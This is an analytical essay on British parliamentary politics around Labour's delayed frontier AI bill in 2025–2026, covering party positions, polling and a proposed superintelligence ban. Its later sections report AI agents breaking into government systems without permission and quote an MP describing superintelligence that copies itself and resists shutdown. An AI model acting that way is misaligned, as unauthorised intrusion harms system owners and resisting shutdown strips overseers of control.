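On 26 March, Holmes asked for an AI bill in the coming King's Speech, and the minister answered with the point-of-use policy and a plan for an "AI growth lab", where firms could test products under temporarily relaxed rules (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speech on 13 May contained no AI bill. Jones (2026) pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that Labour's promise to legislate had already become more tentative between the party's manifesto and its first King's Speech.

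Ministers still found time for other areas of technology. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists measures on cyber security, digital infrastructure and competition. The planned regulating for growth bill was meant to make innovation easier by letting businesses across the economy test new products in sandboxes. It did not require frontier developers to submit models for testing. Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, said sandboxes and growth zones were useful but no substitute for AI legislation.

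The reaction in the Lords was more critical and more widely shared than any in Labour's first year. According to Clement-Jones, Fox asked about the missing bill on 14 May. On 19 May, Clement-Jones called its absence "all the more inexplicable" and said that two Conservatives, Baroness Harding and Lord Taylor, had raised the same question that day. The Bishop of Oxford asked where to find the laws on developing superintelligent AI. Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026) reproduces parts of the debate.

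Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said he had expected a major plan to put Britain in the "AI fast lane", "yet, as many have said, we do not even have an AI Bill". He was criticising the government for not legislating, but the remark came at the end of a passage mostly about productivity, prosperity and falling behind other countries, and he did not say what he wanted in the bill. Baroness Smith of Malvern, replying for the government, said that existing regulators covered most AI systems and praised AISI's work with developers, but gave no reason for leaving the bill out.

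The debate on the King's Speech was the session's best opportunity for a vote in the Commons. Jones and SCL mention no amendment about the promised bill in their accounts of the speech. One may have been tabled without attracting much notice, but neither the Conservatives nor the Liberal Democrats seem to have made it a priority.

### Opposite demands on 20 May

A week after the speech, technology ministers answered questions in the Commons. One MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough when leading scientists were warning of existential risks. Dodds said AISI's tests had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that the law already covered many of those images and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy",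 according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

Collins asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" as part of a longer question about digital sovereignty and Labour's leadership troubles. Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, but he did not mention the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Collins had no second question with which to press him.

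Julia Lopez, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, asked Kendall to guarantee that Britain would not align with any EU technology rules, "including the AI Act". Kendall promised a "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach to regulation. Lopez complained that this was not a clear answer and used her second question to argue that Brexit had given Britain an advantage in AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

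Lopez had a reason to ask about Europe that week, because the King's Speech had included a bill on closer alignment with the EU. The subject was also safer for her party, since her predecessors Andrew Griffith and Alan Mak had used the same line of attack since 2024 and Conservatives agreed about the EU's AI Act more readily than about a British law. Still, a week after ministers had left the promised AI bill out of their programme, the official opposition used its two questions to ask for a guarantee against regulation.

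### Badenoch, Holmes and the Conservative split

Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, spoke about AI at a conference in Westminster on 6 July. She said, "We need to make sure that we don't overregulate", and warned that companies would otherwise not come to Britain at all. Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*, reported that she blamed high energy prices and weak capital markets for making Britain less attractive. She compared AI to the internet in the early 1990s and added, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it."

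Badenoch was warning about regulation in general, and the report of her speech does not mention the promised bill. But she could not easily hold this position and also complain that Labour had not yet regulated frontier developers. When her party was in government, its ministers had expected binding rules to come eventually, but Badenoch believed that nobody could control AI, so she had less reason to prepare any.

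Some Conservative peers were arguing for legislation more strongly than before. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, a short paper dated 3 February 2026, Holmes blamed governments of both parties for a decade without clarity. He wrote that if AI was the "defining opportunity of our generation", as Starmer had said, he could think of no better reason for a bill.

Holmes said that regulators applied the existing principles unevenly, that some fields had no suitable regulator, and that the principles were voluntary. He also said that people harmed by an automated decision often had no clear way to challenge it. He again proposed his own bill, which had no clause on frontier models, but he included frontier AI in a list of subjects that ministers had said might need targeted laws.

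He was also extremely persistent. Parliamentary records show him asking for a consultation or a bill in July and November 2025 and in March, June and July 2026. The November answer was that the minister "cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). His June debate revealed how divided his colleagues were:

- Lord Harper, a former cabinet minister, wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to follow common principles, but no single AI regulator.
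- Harding wanted a commission like the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s worked out ethical rules for embryo research before scientists could do most of what it considered.
- Another Conservative said that more regulation was "the last thing" a growing industry needed and preferred an international framework developed with the United States.
- Markham, from the front bench, thought it impossible for one regulator to cover every field and said he did not know what the government's approach was.

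None of the four proposed the frontier law that Labour had promised. Their disagreement helps explain why the party found it easier to criticise ministers for confusion than to offer an alternative. Holmes disagreed with his leaders about whether to legislate at all, but even the colleagues who wanted some legislation did not agree on his bill.

### Reform UK, the Greens, the SNP and Plaid Cymru

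Plaid Cymru took the clearest position among the smaller parties. In the December debate Ben Lake, the MP for Ceredigion Preseli, called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence until people could understand and control it. He wanted Britain to bring the United States and China together for another safety summit like the one at Bletchley. He praised AI systems with narrow purposes and worried that companies were racing to build more powerful ones without democratic control. He did not ask for the promised bill, which would have done much less than he wanted.

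Reform UK, the Greens and the Scottish National Party made no known statement about the bill's delay in this period, and none of their MPs spoke in the December debate. This is weak evidence of their opinions, since a small party cannot send someone to every ninety-minute debate, and some of their members may have asked written questions or joined the ControlAI campaign. But none of the three parties became a prominent critic of the delay. The three independents who spoke in December had no party organisation to support them.

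Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party also spoke in that debate, about scams and children's homework. He admitted that technology was "over my head in many ways" and did not ask for a frontier law.

### What Burnham inherited

By early July Starmer was leaving office, and people who wanted AI legislation had some reason to hope for a change. According to UK Parliament, a committee chair told Narayan that the Financial Times had reported on 2 July that Burnham's team was "acutely concerned" about an American-centred approach and "unfettered tech boosterism". Doubts about American companies might lead to a frontier law, but they could equally lead to spending on British data centres, which ministers were already supporting.

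Coleman (2026), in *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy*, urged the new leader to pursue both sovereignty and safety. Coleman argued that because Britain had no frontier laboratory of its own, it should build enough computing power and expertise to gain influence with AI companies, then use it to obtain binding safeguards. Because the safeguards came second, a government that followed this advice could have spent years building influence before it legislated.

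Britain also had less reason than before to avoid ever upsetting Washington. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) noted that in June ministers had announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which drew a warning from the American embassy about the burden on US firms. Trump had just issued an order on federal review of new frontier models, though peers in the June debate disagreed about whether the reviews were compulsory.

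On 16 July peers questioned Lloyd about AI legislation again. Clement-Jones asked whether Britain would follow Australia towards mandatory standards, and Holmes asked whether an AI bill would make the rules more coherent. Lloyd said that the government would legislate if it found gaps. Camrose, for the Conservatives, said that his party understood the policy of relying on existing regulators and asked whether those regulators had the staff and skills for it. He also asked whether the new prime minister knew of the policy and supported it. According to Hansard, Lloyd answered the question about resources but did not give the views of Burnham, who was in office five days later.

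## Explanations for the weak challenge, tested against the record

By August 2026 ministers had been putting off the promised bill for two years, and no party appeared to have made them defend the delay in a vote. There are at least six possible reasons for this weak challenge, and several could be true together. The record still helps to separate them, because each would have affected different people at different times. A reason is incomplete if it held back only Conservatives, because the Liberal Democrats' challenge was also weak, or if it ended in mid-2025, because the challenge was still weak in 2026.

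### The Conservatives agreed with the delay

If the Conservatives thought Labour was right to wait, we would expect them to attack regulation more often than its absence, and in the Commons they did. Andrew Griffith called AI rules premature in 2024, Alan Mak and Julia Lopez asked ministers to rule out following the European Union, and Ben Spencer complained about uncertainty without asking for the bill.

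Kemi Badenoch's speech of July 2026 is the clearest evidence, because she led the party and was describing what she wanted for the country. Koopman reported that she wanted Britain to be "ahead of the pack" in developing AI, which meant "being able to keep the AI companies here". AI companies had just raised a record $12.6 billion in six months, almost three-quarters of all venture capital invested in Britain, so a lot of money was at stake for a Conservative worried about frightening investors away.

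Conservative peers fit this explanation less well. Lord Markham wanted the bill quickly in January 2025, and Viscount Camrose repeatedly asked what it would do. Camrose also forced a vote on giving AI principles legal force, which a party firmly opposed to AI rules would be unlikely to do. The Conservatives probably had no settled view about frontier developers and agreed mainly on disliking the EU's law.

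Even for the MPs, agreement does not fully explain the weak challenge, since a party can mock a broken promise that it never wanted the government to keep. But ministers could easily have replied by asking whether a Conservative government would legislate. Conservative ministers had said in February 2024 that it eventually would, while Badenoch was now saying that nobody could control AI. The party therefore had good reason to avoid the question, though this is an inference from its positions and no Conservative admitted it.

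### The case that ministers were right to wait

The Conservatives' silence needs less explaining if delay was good policy, and there was a serious case that it was.

Coleman, who ultimately wanted binding safeguards, pointed out that the leading laboratories operate from the United States and China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. A British law could bind foreign companies that sell in Britain, but its heaviest penalty would be to keep a model off the British market. A developer with customers worldwide might accept that loss, while British hospitals and businesses that relied on the model could suffer badly.

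Early rules may also become outdated quickly. A frontier law has to define which models it covers, and the usual proposal is a threshold based on the computing power used in training. But developers can improve a model after training, for example by letting it work longer on each question, so a fixed threshold could miss a dangerous model and catch a harmless one. Keir Starmer made a general version of this argument in early 2025, when he promised to "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Parker (2025) quoted him in *Great (public) expectations* in order to disagree.

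Finally, voluntary testing was working, at least with some companies. The AI Security Institute had tested more than thirty models by January 2026, and Anthropic later gave it an unreleased model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that shares a model willingly may also explain its weaknesses and answer the testers' questions, whereas a company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law required.

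The main reply is that a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it likes. It might do so because a competitor was catching up, it had new owners, or the American government objected, and Britain would have no legal remedy. Coleman worried that Washington could switch off the technology that runs British hospitals "at six hours' notice". He was writing about the use of models, but testers could lose access in the same way. Ministers told MPs in 2026 that they had been working to keep AISI's access. Voluntary testing is also least dependable for the most alarming models, because their developers have the strongest reason to keep them from outsiders.

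A law would have removed only part of this risk, because a company could still refuse to sell in Britain, and British testers might have no access to a model that never left an American laboratory. But Parliament could address the worry about outdated rules fairly simply, by putting the duty to allow testing in an Act and letting ministers update the threshold by regulation, much as the Conservatives suggested in 2024.

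Other critics argued that delay had economic costs. Parker, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wrote that organisations could not examine the AI models they were paying for. She added that major insurers were trying to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, and that most GPs in a recent study saw the lack of oversight as a barrier to using AI. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* warned that companies might adopt the EU's rules as their standard, which would leave Britain with little influence over those rules. These are better arguments for a general AI law than for the promised bill, because testing a frontier model for help with biological weapons would not tell a GP whether a transcription tool makes mistakes.

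Waiting was easy to defend in 2024 and early 2025, when AISI was new and nobody knew what Donald Trump's administration would tolerate. It became harder to defend later because ministers did little with the time. They never published the consultation. A government that waits in order to learn should be able to say what it needs to find out, but ministers did not adopt the Commons science committee's suggestion of naming a trigger for legislation.

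Conservatives who accepted the case for waiting could still have asked the obvious question of whether the companies were keeping their promises to allow testing. Mak took credit for those promises in January 2025 but did not ask it. This looks more like a lack of interest than a considered defence of voluntary testing.

### There was no bill to vote on

One explanation is that critics asked questions because they had no bill to amend, and would have turned to votes once a suitable one arrived. Many peers did behave this way. They defeated the government five times over AI and copyright when they had a data bill to amend, and in 2026 Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones used the cyber security bill to propose much stronger powers over dangerous systems.

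Peers considered the data bill until early February 2025 and again in May and June, and the AI amendments they voted on concerned copyright and automated decisions. A clause on frontier testing might have been outside the bill's scope, but Kidron had managed to fit copyright into it even though it was mostly about sharing information.

The explanation is much weaker in the Commons, where opposition parties can use an opposition day to debate a motion without a bill. The Conservatives or the Liberal Democrats could have drafted a one-sentence motion regretting the delay and made Labour MPs vote on it.

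To explain why Westminster oppositions vote against the government so often, Torun Dewan and Arthur Spirling argued in 2011 that opposition members can gain by voting together against government bills, even bills they prefer to the existing law, because united opposition can win them a better policy. This argument fits the present case badly because Labour's policy was to do nothing for the time being, which left the Conservatives no bill to improve by threatening to vote it down.

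### Voters wanted rules but cared more about other things

British voters strongly supported AI regulation throughout the period. The longest-running measure comes from surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen, a social research organisation, ran the second survey in November 2024 (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). In that survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

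NatCen asked "What would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used?" and let people choose any number of answers from a list. The answer about laws covered both banning certain uses and guiding all the others. Choosing it is weaker than demanding a law, and it wasn't specifically about frontier developers.

Three other surveys included questions closer to Labour's pledge. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) describes a YouGov poll in which 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI. ControlAI campaigns for such testing, and a campaign group's wording can raise support. But Parker reported that 82% also supported mandatory safety testing in the Ada Lovelace Institute's own poll in late 2025. The research group Diffusion.Au also asked about AISI in December 2025 and published the results in its *UK Compass* and on a shorter page, *UK AI Compass*.

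| Fieldwork | Source | UK adults | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 | Laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% |
| 16–17 January 2025 | ControlAI | 2,344 | Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
| 16–17 January 2025 | ControlAI | 2,344 | AISI to become a regulator | 74% |
| Late 2025 | Parker | 1,928 | Mandatory safety testing | 82% |
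| Late 2025 | Parker | 1,928 | No release until a product is proved safe, "even if this slows things down" | 89% |
| December 2025 | *UK Compass* | 2,774 after weighting | Stronger laws to make AI safe and secure | 85% |
| December 2025 | *UK AI Compass* | 2,774 after weighting | "Real powers" for AISI or a similar body | 78% |

None of these figures is broken down by party, and the nearest comparison uses political outlook. Sippy, Margetts, Modhvadia and colleagues (2025), in the British Social Attitudes chapter *Artificial intelligence*, used the November 2024 survey to compare the most left-wing third of people with the most right-wing third. Laws and regulation would reassure 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, income and education, but income and digital skills mattered more than politics. The researchers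 had expected a larger gap, partly because American conservatives tend to see AI as risky but still oppose regulating it.

An older YouGov poll, conducted on 18 and 19 October 2023, asked voters about several AI proposals, and ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) described the agreement among them as "not polarised along party political lines". So a Conservative leader could probably have called for frontier rules without angering Conservative voters, and a leader who warned against overregulation did not obviously represent their views.

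Very few people, however, thought AI was one of the country's main problems. In January, YouGov (2026) asked people to pick up to three of "the most important issues facing the UK at this time" from a list. Only 5% chose technology and AI, compared with 54% for the cost of living and 47% for immigration. Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) asked "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?" and then what other important issues people saw. Only 3% of people mentioned AI or technology at all, and 1% named it as the most important issue.

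| Percentage naming AI or technology | All | Conservative | Labour | Liberal Democrat | Reform UK | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18–19 January 2026, 2,121 adults in Great Britain, up to three issues from a list | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Ipsos, 5–11 August 2026, 995 adults in Great Britain, main and other important issues | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The two polls used different questions, so the lower figure in August does not show that interest fell. The Ipsos party figures are also very rough. Only 61 Liberal Democrat supporters took part, and 4% of them is two or three people.

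### How a popular policy wins few votes

Voters choose between parties, each with dozens of policies. A voter who supports mandatory testing but worries mostly about rent will probably choose the party with the best housing policy, even if that party has no interest in AI. AI can change her vote only if she cares about it more than most other issues, notices that the parties differ on it, and believes that the party she prefers on AI would act.

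Few voters met all of these conditions. The Ipsos figures suggest that hardly anyone cared enough. When YouGov asked half its sample in January what the Liberal Democrats were most focused on, 64% did not know. *UK Compass* found that 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI at all. In January 2025 the polling company Survation found that 55% of 1,072 British adults did not trust Starmer to make sure AI benefited society as a whole, according to Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025). Distrust of ministers might have helped an opposition party, but people who distrusted Starmer did not necessarily trust Badenoch more.

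*UK Compass* argues that issue rankings understate how much AI matters to voters, because people meet it in hiring, prices and hospital appointments without calling it AI. In its survey, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and voters who had left Labour since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. In April 2026, 48% of the 2,000 people surveyed for King's College London's *AI and the future of work* said they would rather avoid AI, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

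These worries may well have affected votes, but the survey cannot show that AI drove anyone away from Labour, because people who are pessimistic about the economy may be pessimistic about new technology for the same reasons. And a party trying to win over people worried about their jobs would have talked about jobs rather than AISI's legal status, which would not have interested most of them.

City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reported that by June 2026 AI was becoming a more prominent subject at Westminster, with politicians divided between speeding up its use and addressing public concerns. The August figures suggest that this had not yet changed which issues voters named as important. Coleman wanted Andy Burnham to take AI safety seriously but doubted that Burnham's constituents "were losing sleep" over access to the newest models.

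Low public interest therefore explains fairly well why neither large opposition party used its own debating time for the bill. It is a poor explanation for the Lords, whose members never face an election. Copyright was also absent from YouGov's list and the answers Ipsos recorded, yet Conservative peers voted on it in large numbers. An organised industry backed Kidron, but nobody organised voters in the same way for frontier testing.

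The American political scientist John Petrocik developed the related idea of issue ownership, that parties campaign on the subjects voters already trust them to handle. In January 2026, 73% of people told YouGov that Reform UK was focused on immigration, and 56% said the Greens were focused on the environment. For technology and AI, the figures were 5% for Labour, 2% for the Conservatives and the Greens, and 1% for Reform and the Liberal Democrats. This lack of ownership may be why no party campaigned on the subject.

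Petrocik's idea has two problems here. YouGov asked what parties were focused on, while issue ownership is about which party people think is competent on an issue. The idea also doesn't explain why the Liberal Democrats raised AI legislation at least ten times in a year. A party can take up an issue that no party owns because it would like to own it.

### Growth and good relations with Washington came first

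One possible explanation is that every party put investment and the American alliance ahead of AI rules. If so, criticism of the delay should have been rare in all of them, and critics should have avoided annoying the United States. This explanation fits ministers better than their opponents. Labour sources blamed Trump's election for the February 2025 postponement, and Centre Think Tank also thought Britain was wary of rules that might soon diverge from American priorities.

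The Liberal Democrats did the opposite of what this explanation predicts. They criticised Labour for joining the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration on AI, and in 2026 they made dependence on American technology companies the main theme of their AI policy. Conservatives talked constantly about growth, but fear of Washington did not stop their peers from voting to require AI companies, many of them American, to disclose what they had trained their models on.

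Putting growth first did not mean following public opinion, either. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, 39% of UK adults saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 people for the report between 30 May and 4 June 2025 (Oxford Internet Institute, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*). In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late 2025 poll, only 38% of respondents thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

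A concern for growth could also have led the Conservatives to demand the bill. Camrose and Spencer both said that uncertainty was bad for business, and ministers could have ended that uncertainty by publishing a narrow law. The party preferred to argue that regulation drives companies away, so its commitment to growth explains little of its weak challenge unless the party also agreed with the delay.

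### Copyright and children's safety took up the time

MPs and peers who followed technology had many issues to cover. In January 2025 more Conservative backbenchers asked about copyright than about any other part of the government's AI plan, and much of the December 2025 debate on AI safety was about chatbots, scams and children.

Frontier regulation was more popular than these subjects in *UK AI Compass*. In that poll, 78% wanted AISI or a similar body to have real powers, while 70% said that creators should give permission and receive payment when AI companies use their work, and 67% wanted tighter restrictions on children's use of AI. But writers and parents could describe harm that had already happened, which supporters of frontier testing seldom could.

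If competition for time had been the main problem, pressure over the frontier bill should have grown after the data bill became law in June 2025, but it grew only in rhetoric. Attention to one subject also did not always displace the other, since Kidron campaigned on both copyright and dangerous AI systems.

This explanation is most convincing for parties with few specialists. Clement-Jones and Victoria Collins spoke for the Liberal Democrats on nearly all technology issues, so their work on copyright left them less time for frontier models. It is less convincing for the Conservatives, who had more MPs and far more peers.

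### Critics were waiting for the consultation

Ministers spent the first half of 2025 promising a consultation that never appeared. Critics who believed them had a reason to wait, since attacking a policy a month before its publication can look foolish. If this explains the weak challenge, complaints should have grown louder as the promise became less believable.

The timing fits well. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, thought in late 2024 that the bill was coming soon, but by March 2025 she was worried. In early December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill", as Parker noted. Hersey took this to mean there would be no overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future (*UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, 2025). In January 2026 Clement-Jones attacked ministers for failing to publish even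 a consultation, and in May peers from several parties asked why the King's Speech had no bill.

Kendall's wording may have prolonged the wait slightly. Labour's manifesto had promised rules for a handful of companies, not an all-encompassing bill, so she did not quite break the pledge by rejecting one. But Peter Kyle had turned the narrow bill into a "comprehensive" one earlier that year, and Kendall did not revive the narrow version, so critics were left without either bill.

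Waiting for a consultation cannot explain why the opposition's challenge stayed weak afterwards. By the summer of 2026 nobody could reasonably have expected a consultation soon, and there was still no sign of a vote.

The political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz argued in the 1960s that powerful people often get their way by making sure a question never comes up for decision. They called this a non-decision. The missing consultation had some of this effect, because it left critics with no text to amend and no formal refusal to attack. But Bachrach and Baratz were mainly interested in grievances that those in power keep off the public agenda. Labour put frontier AI in its manifesto and its first King's Speech, and ministers answered questions about it for two years. The opposition parties were also free to choose it for their own debating days.

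### Why the Liberal Democrats did not press harder

The Liberal Democrats' weak challenge is the hardest to explain, because they wanted AI legislation, did not mind offending Washington and could force a vote in the Commons.

The Liberal Democrats' challenge was weak partly because the promised bill was not the law they wanted. Their policy was a single regulator for every sector, and a testing duty for a few frontier companies would have been a small part of that. The party was also not united behind the testing duty. Martin Wrigley twice told ministers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and the party's 2025 policy paper opposed licensing AI, but Clement-Jones spoke favourably about licensing in January 2026.

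A vote would also have used up one of the party's three opposition days on a motion it was certain to lose. In the Ipsos poll, 4% of its supporters considered the subject important, and in the YouGov poll 7% did. More of them named health in both polls, and a debate on the National Health Service would have interested many more people.

These reasons would have mattered less if the Liberal Democrats had cared more about the bill. An amendment to the King's Speech in May 2026 would not have used up an opposition day. The Speaker might not have called it for a vote, but tabling it would have taken very little effort. If the party had been holding back only because it expected a consultation, it should have become much more forceful after December 2025. It did ask more questions, but its April 2026 AI policy announcement did not mention Labour's broken promise. The best explanation is that the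 party sincerely wanted AI rules but gave this bill a low priority, as most of its voters would have.

The table rates how well each explanation accounts for the two main opposition parties and for the other critics, who were mostly crossbenchers, Labour backbenchers and committee members.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence to August 2026 | Conservatives | Liberal Democrats | Other critics |
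|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed with the delay | Attacks on regulation and no demand for the bill | True of the Commons front bench, while peers were divided | Strong for MPs, partial for peers | Weak, apart from doubts like Wrigley's | Weak |
| There was no bill to vote on | Questions at first, then votes once a suitable bill arrives | Peers used other bills, but no opposition day on the delay is known | Weak | Partial, mainly for peers | Strong |
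| Voters ranked AI low | Parties use their own debating time for other subjects | 3% to 5% named AI, but peers fought hard over copyright, which also ranked low | Partial | Strong for MPs, weak for peers | Weak for peers, partial for MPs |
| Growth and Washington came first | Little criticism from any party, and none that might annoy the United States | Fits ministers, but the Liberal Democrats criticised dependence on American companies | Partial, for growth only | Weak | Weak |
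| Copyright and children's safety took up the time | More pressure after June 2025 | More questions, but no known vote | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Critics were waiting for a consultation | Louder complaints as the promise becomes less believable | Complaints grew from December 2025, but no known vote followed | Weak | Partial, until December 2025 | Strong in the first year, weak later |

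## September and October 2026: a proposed ban on superintelligence and a call for a pause

In September 2026 a Labour MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support it, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, called for a worldwide pause. All three demands went much further than the AI bill Labour had promised, which would mainly have required a few companies to hand over their models for testing. Critics of Labour's AI policy were now much louder, but many wanted a different law from the one Labour had promised.

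### Attacks, a resignation and calls to slow down

During 2026, some AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into computer systems without permission. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, on what she called "the OpenAI cyberattack", which had already been reported to the FBI. She was amazed at how far down the news she had to scroll to find it. By October, Breese was describing reports that agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Davies (2026) wrote in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by their own systems.

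Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that AI companies had failed to "act responsibly" and that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese credited the resignation with making the public aware of superintelligence. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of autonomous bots could take over the internet, as Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) noted. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Conservatives had warned for two years that regulation would drive AI companies away, but this was harder to argue when the heads of the largest companies wanted to slow down.

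These events explain why politicians got more attention in September, but they did not lead to the proposals. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the proposed ban, had announced his bill in July. The reports Breese cites about American and Canadian government websites appeared on 25 September and 1 October, after Sobel had introduced the bill.

### How Sobel introduced the bill

Sobel also chaired Parliament's human rights committee, which made its own call for AI legislation that autumn. His first request had been much closer to Labour's pledge. In a 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, he argued that the government's AI bill could target the most powerful systems and leave specialised tools free to develop. He thought AISI was well placed to become the regulator. By the following July no government bill was in sight, and Sobel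 hoped his own would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which on most sitting Tuesdays and Wednesdays lets one backbencher speak in the Commons for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. Another MP may speak against it for the same length of time, and the House then decides whether to give leave, or permission, to introduce the bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) lists leave for Sobel's bill among the decisions of 8 September. Giving leave does not mean approving a bill's contents, and many such bills are never debated again.

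The procedure's main attraction is publicity, because the MP speaks at a busy time of day and needs no help from ministers. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to copy itself and resist shutdown. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty and urged MPs to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

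### What the bill would ban

ControlAI drafted the bill, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported. The group's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses, though the version before Parliament may differ in places.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously harm British security by overpowering, evading or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids comparing a machine with people across thousands of tasks. It might also cover a system that few people would call superintelligent, such as a hacking program that could disable police networks.

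Developers cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will cross that line, so the draft also regulates what it calls precursors:

- **Computing power.** The Home Secretary could require large suppliers of AI computing to record who their customers were, how much they used and, where known, what they used it for.
- **Dangerous skills.** There are four of these: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing technologies such as biological weapons. They count only if an AI system can exercise them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, for example by filtering training data.
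- **Automated AI research.** The draft bans this outright. A laboratory would commit an offence if it let AI systems carry out much of its AI research and shape the aims or methods, unless a person approved them before each important stage.

Anyone who deliberately or recklessly worked towards superintelligence, or who knowingly deployed or operated it, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research, even if the result fell far short of superintelligence. After a conviction for developing or running superintelligence, the court would have to confiscate the model and normally order it destroyed.

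Under the draft, any deliberate attempt to make an AI system much better at one of the four skills would count as a step towards superintelligence, and good intentions would not be a defence. For example, a security company might train an AI to break into software by itself so that the company could fix the flaws before criminals found them. On a plain reading, its staff would risk the same life sentence as someone trying to build a system that could overpower the state.

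Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to any AI system and test it without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could suspend work that seemed likely to break the law. If one of the dangerous skills was becoming a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction to a company that had done nothing illegal. The direction would last up to six months and could be renewed. Abroad, the government would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence and hold ministerial meetings about it at least twice a year.

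The promised bill, as far as ministers had described it, included no power to stop anyone from building or releasing a model. Sobel's bill did, but it would have covered only activities in Britain. An American company could still have legally built superintelligence in the United States, so the plan depended heavily on the treaty.

### What happened on 13 November

The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for Friday 13 November, but MPs do not seem to have debated it. Six days later, Davies reported that a debate led by Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake was the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which would have been wrong if MPs had already debated Sobel's bill.

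This usually happens to such bills. On Fridays they come after bills that have priority, and when time runs out a clerk reads the remaining titles aloud. One MP can then stop a bill by calling "Object", without giving a reason. A Commons transcript from 2025 on Westminster Brief shows this happening to one bill after another, each of which then received a new date. A sponsor can also postpone a bill. Either way there is no division, so there is no list of the MPs who supported or opposed the proposed ban.

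### The letter to Burnham

On 11 September, three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement in 2027. They suggested starting with "a coalition of the willing", according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Fifteen of them were former ministers. The group included Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, Labour's John McDonnell, the Conservative former minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Stan reported that Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians had all signed, but did not give totals by party. The SNP signatures were new, since the party had made no known statement about the promised bill in the previous year.

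ControlAI both drafted the bill and published the letter. By its own account, it had begun briefing parliamentarians on the risk of extinction from superintelligence in November 2024 and had since reached more than 150 of them, along with the prime minister's office. The letter therefore partly reflects how well one group had organised. But Baroness Kidron's copyright campaign had also relied on organised support, which critics of the government's failure to introduce a frontier AI bill had lacked in 2025. ControlAI was now providing some of that support, including a finished bill that an MP could introduce.

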